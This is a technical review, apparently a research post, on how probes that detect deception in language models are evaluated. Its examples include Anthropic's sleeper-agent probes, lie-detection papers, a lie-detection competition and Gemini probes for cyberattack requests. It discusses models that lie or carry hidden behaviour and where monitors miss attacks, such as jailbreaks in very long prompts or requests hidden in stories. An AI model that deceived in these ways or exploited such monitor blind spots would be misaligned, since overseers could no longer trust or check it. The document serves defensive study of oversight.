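Anthropic scored 1,000 random directions in activation space on its sleeper-agent task. Most performed poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3% without any training.

A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular feature, so it may seem surprising that any of them work. But the spread of scores within each group also shrinks relative to the total spread of the activations. Suppose that spread is divided fairly evenly over many dimensions. The gap between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations, is then roughly

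*Z* × (distance between the group means) / (total spread within a group),

where *Z* is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and the number of dimensions has cancelled out. The largest of 1,000 draws is typically about 3.2. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 95.3% at that draw implies a ratio of about 0.73. A typical direction would then have an AUROC of about 0.64, or 0.36 if it happened to point the wrong way.

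The best random direction therefore shows that the two kinds of prompt were very far apart in the model's activations, which Anthropic also found by other means. When the prompts are this far apart, a high AUROC is weaker evidence that a probe has found the intended feature.

Still, finding the best of 1,000 random directions requires labels, and Anthropic built its probes without labels from the task. Those probes scored above 99%. None of the 1,000 random directions did, so the 3/*n* rule suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of random directions would score that high.

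Al Zami and colleagues test whether a direction scores better than chance by comparing it with 1,000 random directions on the same responses and at the same layer. They call the central 95% of the random directions' AUROCs the random band, and a direction counts as better than random only if its AUROC is above the band's upper edge. A new set of random directions moves that edge by up to about 0.01, so they treat scores within 0.01 of it as undecided.

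Comparing a score with the random band is a much stricter test than checking whether its AUROC differs from 0.5. The usual P value uses a standard error calculated as if the true area were 0.5, according to the manual for GraphPad's statistics software. With 78 lies and 112 honest answers, that standard error is 0.043, so scores unrelated to the labels would exceed 0.58 only 2.5% of the time. The random band on those responses extends to 0.733, so it includes the persona direction's 0.721, even though that AUROC is about five standard errors above 0.5.

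The two tests give different results because they concern different kinds of chance. The P value measures the evidence that the two groups' scores really differ, and they almost certainly do. The band shows how well a direction that wasn't chosen to detect lying can score because of other differences between the groups, such as the topic of the questions.

A direction whose score falls inside the band could still be detecting lies. On the full set of hazardous-knowledge replies, the band extends to 0.926, so even a good detector has little room to score above it.

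A random direction may also be too easy to beat. In Anthropic's experiment, directions built from simple factual questions unrelated to danger or deception had AUROCs of up to 0.987. Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a second baseline from 35 randomly chosen characters, divided into groups the same sizes as their deceptive and honest ones. The persona direction's average AUROC over five datasets was 0.899, while only 2.5% of these random contrasts exceeded 0.814. But the gain of 0.101 from adding ten new characters was unremarkable, since about one in six random additions produced at least as large a gain.

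### Choosing the layer and sign afterwards

A researcher who tries several versions of a probe and reports the best one is partly selecting for luck. If the random directions' scores on the 78 lies and 112 honest answers are roughly normally distributed, the random band implies a standard deviation of about 0.12. The best of 16 random directions would then have an AUROC of about 0.71 on average. If the researcher could also reverse the sign of each direction, that average would rise to about 0.75, which is above the band's upper edge of 0.733.

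Picking the best of 16 layers inflates a score slightly less than picking the best of 16 unrelated directions, because neighbouring layers tend to give similar scores. But scores can still differ widely between layers. On hazardous knowledge, the instruction-pair probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20, 0.967 at layer 36, 0.936 at layer 40 and 0.828 at layer 44. Al Zami and colleagues had chosen the middle layer, 40, in advance, and they label the results at layers 36 and 44 as chosen after seeing the scores.

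Their persona direction for Qwen is a more extreme case. At the middle layer, its average AUROC was 0.453 when they set the sign and scale on one dataset and tested on the others. At a later layer, which they found only by looking through the results, it was 0.852. A reader who saw only the second number would think the method worked on Qwen. An ordinary trained probe did about equally well at that layer, so the high score isn't evidence of an advantage for the persona method there.

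Choosing a probe's sign after seeing the results is easier to overlook, because there are only two options. The knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.378 on a set of denials from Gemma, with an interval from 0.275 to 0.489. Reversing the direction would give 0.622 and an interval entirely above 0.5, which would look like a modest success. Al Zami and colleagues had fixed the sign before testing, so they report a failure. Anthropic likewise kept the original signs of probes built from ambiguous questions, although some would have done better reversed.

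Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the layer and sign on separate data and testing once. If they have no separate data, they can choose the best layer and sign for each random direction on the test set before calculating the band, so that the random scores are inflated in the same way.

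## What published probe evaluations report

Of the eight probe evaluations from 2025 and 2026 compared here, six report AUROC, three report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, and none lists AUPRC or average precision among its metrics. These papers aren't a random sample of the field.

Seven of the eight evaluations concern lying or deception. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes can detect false answers from Chinese language models trained to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim) covers spam and dishonesty.

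The eighth paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), is about misuse. It describes probes that score whether a user is asking Google's Gemini models for help with a cyberattack. The paper is a useful comparison because Google has deployed probes based on this work.

| Paper | Target | Share of positives in the test set | Headline metric | Other metrics | Source of the threshold | Intervals |
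|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moustafa and colleagues | Lies | Not stated | AUROC | Recall | Default probability of 0.5 | No |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Spam, dishonesty | 50% | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | The 1% rate; source of the negatives not stated | Not stated |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Lies | Varies; 6.5% for hazardous knowledge | AUROC | Balanced accuracy; recall at 1%, 5% and 10% | Control responses, or each dataset's honest answers | 95%, bootstrap |
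| Natarajan and colleagues | Deception | 50–75% in nine of ten datasets | AUROC | None | None | No |
| Kumar | Deception | 50% | AUROC | Accuracy, F1 | Not stated in the methods | 95%, bootstrap |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Falsehoods in role-play | 50% | AUROC | None | None | Not in the main text |
| Casademunt and colleagues | False answers on censored topics | Not in the main text | Balanced accuracy | Shares of true and false answers flagged | 1% of control responses | Standard errors |
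| Kramár and colleagues | Requests for cyberattacks | Attacks and benign prompts scored separately | Weighted error | False-positive and miss rates for each dataset | Validation data | On the weighted error only |

The absence of AUPRC is a limited loss because in most of these test sets, at least half the responses are deceptive. A random ranking would already have an AUPRC of 0.5 or more, and the score would be a poor guide to how well a probe detects rare deception. The rarest positives in the table are the lies about hazardous knowledge, at 6.5%, which is still several times the likely rate of serious deception in ordinary use. Yeats and colleagues report a form of AUPRC, but for mistakes in tool calls.

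A bigger gap is that only three of the papers report results at a strict false-positive rate, and those three don't all fix the rate on the same kind of responses. Casademunt and colleagues fix it on control responses, while Al Zami and colleagues also fix it on honest answers from the same dataset as the lies.

The two papers without AUROC both compare probes with language models prompted to give a verdict. A yes-or-no verdict has only one threshold, so error rates are the natural common measure. Casademunt and colleagues set the probe's threshold to flag only 1% of control responses but put no such limit on the prompted models, so their comparison isn't quite even. A probe that ranks answers well could have lower balanced accuracy for that reason alone. On Qwen3-32B, the probe did worse than the censored model did when asked to classify its own answers, and about as well on a smaller Qwen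 model.

Casademunt and colleagues also left out ambiguous answers. An answer counts as truthful only if another language model gives it an honesty score above 50 out of 100, and it mentions more than half of the reference facts and contradicts none. It counts as untruthful if it scores 50 or less and mentions at most half of the facts. Leaving out the rest makes the labels more reliable, but a monitor in use would have to score those answers too. They report that other labelling rules gave qualitatively similar results.

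### Separability and transfer

Moustafa and colleagues chose AUROC to measure how well a model's activations separate truthful from deceptive states. They accept that a deployed detector would need a strict limit on false positives, because wrongly flagging honest responses penalizes honest behaviour.

The AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of lie and tested on another measures separation along the direction the probe learned, not separability in general. When Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on four Liars' Bench datasets at two layers of a Mistral model, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.47. Their "upper-bound" probe, trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half, averaged 0.93.

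The upper-bound probe reads activations after a follow-up question and can use any cue that distinguishes the lies in that dataset, so it may not be detecting deception either. But its score shows that a low score for a transferred probe is poor evidence that the activations can't be separated. Natarajan and colleagues found a similar gap on Gemma 2 9B. Their instruction-pair probe with the default prompts had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, while probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

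In stress tests like those of von Klinski and colleagues, AUROC has an advantage over recall at a low false-positive rate. The DolusChat probe scored an AUROC of 0.03 on correct answers that break a formatting rule, which means it ranked the answers almost exactly backwards. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a backwards probe would detect about 0% of the lies and a random one about 1%, so recall would barely distinguish them.

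### Recall without a false-positive rate

Moustafa and colleagues also report recall at a probability threshold of 0.5, but not the false-positive rate. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, at the shallower of the two layers, their logistic-regression probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a recall of 0.96. A difference-of-means probe at the same layer had an AUROC of 0.62 and a recall of 0.00. The two probes rank the responses about equally well, and nearly all the difference in recall comes from where the threshold falls among their scores.

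A probe can have high recall even if it usually ranks lies below honest answers. At the deeper layer, the logistic-regression probe had a recall of 0.76 and an AUROC of 0.31. AUROC is the share of pairs of one lie and one honest answer in which the lie scores higher. Every lie above the threshold outscores every honest answer below it, so if *f* is the false-positive rate, the AUROC is at least 0.76 × (1 − *f*). Since the AUROC is 0.31, *f* must be at least 59%. The same reasoning gives a false-positive rate of at least 33% at the shallower layer.

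Moustafa and colleagues take the higher recall at the shallower layer as a sign of a more stable decision boundary. AUROC is also higher at that layer on this dataset, but the recall figures add little because lowering the threshold can raise recall at either layer.

Natarajan and colleagues draw a conclusion about false positives from AUROC alone. On one MASK dataset, changing the training prompts raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, which they describe as a substantial reduction in the burden of false positives. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, catching 80% of the lies would mean flagging about 90% of the honest answers before the change and 54% after it. The reduction is large, but a monitor that flags about half of all honest answers is still useless for most purposes.

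The 0.697 is also the best result among probes trained for different types of deception, and that probe was chosen on the same data used to score it. Natarajan and colleagues disclose this and checked the choice by picking the best probe on one half of each dataset and testing it on the other. Over ten random splits of this dataset, they picked the same probe nine times. With the listed 125 dishonest and 84 honest answers, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.04, so chance can't explain a rise of 0.32. The gain from the single probe that did best on average is much harder to judge, because it raised the mean over ten datasets by only 0.032 and was reported without a confidence interval.

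Intervals don't correct for wrong labels or examples. On instructed lies, Kumar reports an AUROC of 0.998 for the 4-billion-parameter model, with an interval from 0.996 to 1.000. This precisely estimates how well the probe separates the two system prompts, which may differ from how well it detects lies.

### A few positives in training, half in testing

Tyagi and Heimersheim consider a developer who has confirmed only a handful of misaligned responses but has plenty of ordinary ones. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, together with either an equal number of negatives or all the available negatives (1,750 for spam emails and 340 for MASK). They kept every test set half positive so that the imbalance in training wouldn't skew the metrics.

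Accuracy and AUPRC would need the protection of an even split between honest and deceptive responses, but AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate don't. For a given total number of responses, an even split gives close to the smallest standard error for AUROC, which is useful when labelling capacity is limited. But honest responses are easier to obtain here, and estimating recall at a 1% false-positive rate requires many of them.

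These are the average changes from using all the negatives instead of an equal number, for the five types of probe with the highest AUROCs:

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
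| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The text messages test whether probes trained on emails still work on a different kind of spam. With 1 to 10 positive training examples, the extra negatives slightly raised AUROC but lowered recall at the strict threshold, a loss that a developer who looked only at AUROC would have missed. On MASK, the gain in AUROC almost disappears with more positive training examples, but the gain in recall does not.

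Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write additional spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Reporting both metrics was worthwhile because recall rose four times as much as AUROC. Adding ten or twenty times as many generated emails made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of those emails.

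The study simulates a shortage of training examples, not the rarity of deception in use. When deception is rare, a small gain in recall at a 1% false positive rate would raise precision only slightly. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, an increase in recall from 30% to 33.4% would raise precision from 2.9% to 3.2%.

The developer in this scenario also couldn't measure the gains. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the probes' settings in advance for their main results, because someone with so few positives couldn't spare any for tuning. Such a developer couldn't spare any for testing either. An AUROC of 0.9 measured on three deceptive responses would have a standard error of about 0.12, more than twice the gain on MASK, however many honest responses there were. The results are therefore useful advice on how to train a probe, but a developer who followed it would have to trust the probe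 based largely on other people's tests.

### A competition ranked by mean AUROC

Several of these papers average AUROC over datasets, and Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition organised by Cadenza Labs and others, ranked its entries the same way. Al Zami and colleagues describe ten held-out datasets containing lies from models fine-tuned or prompted to lie. The competition had one track for black-box detectors, which don't use the model's activations, and another for white-box detectors, which can.

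Mean AUROC over ten datasets is higher for detectors that work on many kinds of lie. Each dataset has the same weight, so an increase from 0.50 to 0.60 on one dataset raises the mean as much as an increase from 0.90 to 1.00 on another. Like any average of separate AUROCs, the mean doesn't show whether one threshold would work across datasets.

Ranking one dataset backwards can greatly lower a detector's mean AUROC. Al Zami and colleagues applied their detectors to the eight datasets they could read and recomputed the means of the 30 published entries on the same eight. The sum of their persona and knowledge directions had a mean AUROC of 0.657, which would have placed it 16th. It scored only 0.189 on one dataset, and reversing its sign on that dataset alone would have raised the mean to 0.735.

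The persona direction alone averaged 0.705, which would have ranked 11th, and an instruction-pair probe averaged 0.784, which would have ranked 5th. The order was different on Llama's five Liars' Bench datasets, where the sum averaged 0.906 and an instruction-pair probe 0.778. This shows how much a mean AUROC depends on the models and datasets used, but not which detector is better in general, because both the models and the lies differ.

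Even the choice of tokens moved the detectors several places. Al Zami and colleagues had followed the competition's starter kit and left out the tokens in which a model reasons before answering. When they kept those tokens, the sum of the two directions rose from 16th place to 7th, and the persona direction rose from 11th to 3rd. The uncertainty interval for the sum's original place runs from 13th to 20th, so small differences in the middle of the table mean very little.

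The ranking also does not account for how much computation each detector needs. The top entries question the model, which takes extra computation. For example, the winner on the held-out white-box datasets has the suspect model judge its own transcript and uses that judgement as the score. Someone investigating one suspicious model can easily do this, but a company checking every response may prefer a probe that needs less computation.

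### Error rates and costs for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues compare several probes with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. They report costs as well as error rates, which they give separately for four kinds of benign prompt and five kinds of attack. The simplest probe in their comparison averages a linear score over all tokens. The "window" probe, which they selected for further tests, computes a weighted average score for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

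| | Mean linear probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, very long | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Security questions, short | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Security conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
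| Over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Hidden in a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Reporting separate rates for ordinary prompts and benign security questions avoids mixing easy negatives with hard ones. Benign security questions resemble attacks, much as honest answers under pressure resemble lies. For a deception probe, the corresponding groups are control responses, which match the ordinary prompts, and honest responses from the same setting as the deceptive ones, which match the security questions.

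The mean linear probe misses nearly all attacks placed in very long prompts, which can run to a million tokens. Averaging probably dilutes the signal from the few tokens that carry the harmful request. A version that takes the maximum of a moving average misses only 1.73% of these attacks, but it flags 13.55% of ordinary long prompts and 75.41% of benign security conversations. The main results don't include AUROC, so readers can't tell how much a better threshold would reduce either probe's errors.

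Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on validation data that contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. They gave the false-positive rate a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5, because they want to flag almost no ordinary prompts. Benign security questions have a weight of only 2 in the final score, because flagging some of them is acceptable.

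These weights combine rarity and cost as the expected-cost formula does. Here π is the share of prompts that are attacks, and *C*ₘ and *C*ₐ are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The threshold that minimises 50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate also minimises expected cost if π*C*ₘ is one tenth of (1 − π)*C*ₐ. The weights therefore correspond to a missed attack being about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and about 100 times as bad if one in 1,000 is.

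Precision would still be low at such rates. In a million short prompts with 100 attacks, the window probe would catch about 91 attacks and flag about 7,000 ordinary prompts, so only 1.3% of its flags would be correct. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain cases to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. They report that the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models, and that one combination had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

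Their main table doesn't support their claim that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested. That probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so their more cautious claim of comparable performance at far lower cost is better supported.

Some of the uncertainty comes from small test sets. All the false-positive rates on benign security conversations are multiples of 1/61, so there were probably 61 conversations, of which the window probe flagged seven. The exact 95% confidence interval for the window probe's false-positive rate runs from about 5% to 22%.

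Kramár and colleagues measured how much results vary with a probe's random starting point, which most uncertainty intervals for deception probes leave out. They trained each probe from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest validation error, and used resampling to estimate how often one type of probe would beat another. They estimated that the window probe would beat the mean linear probe every time, but would beat a design found by an automated search only 51% of the time. These results come from prepared test sets, and the paper's main results don't include error rates from live use.
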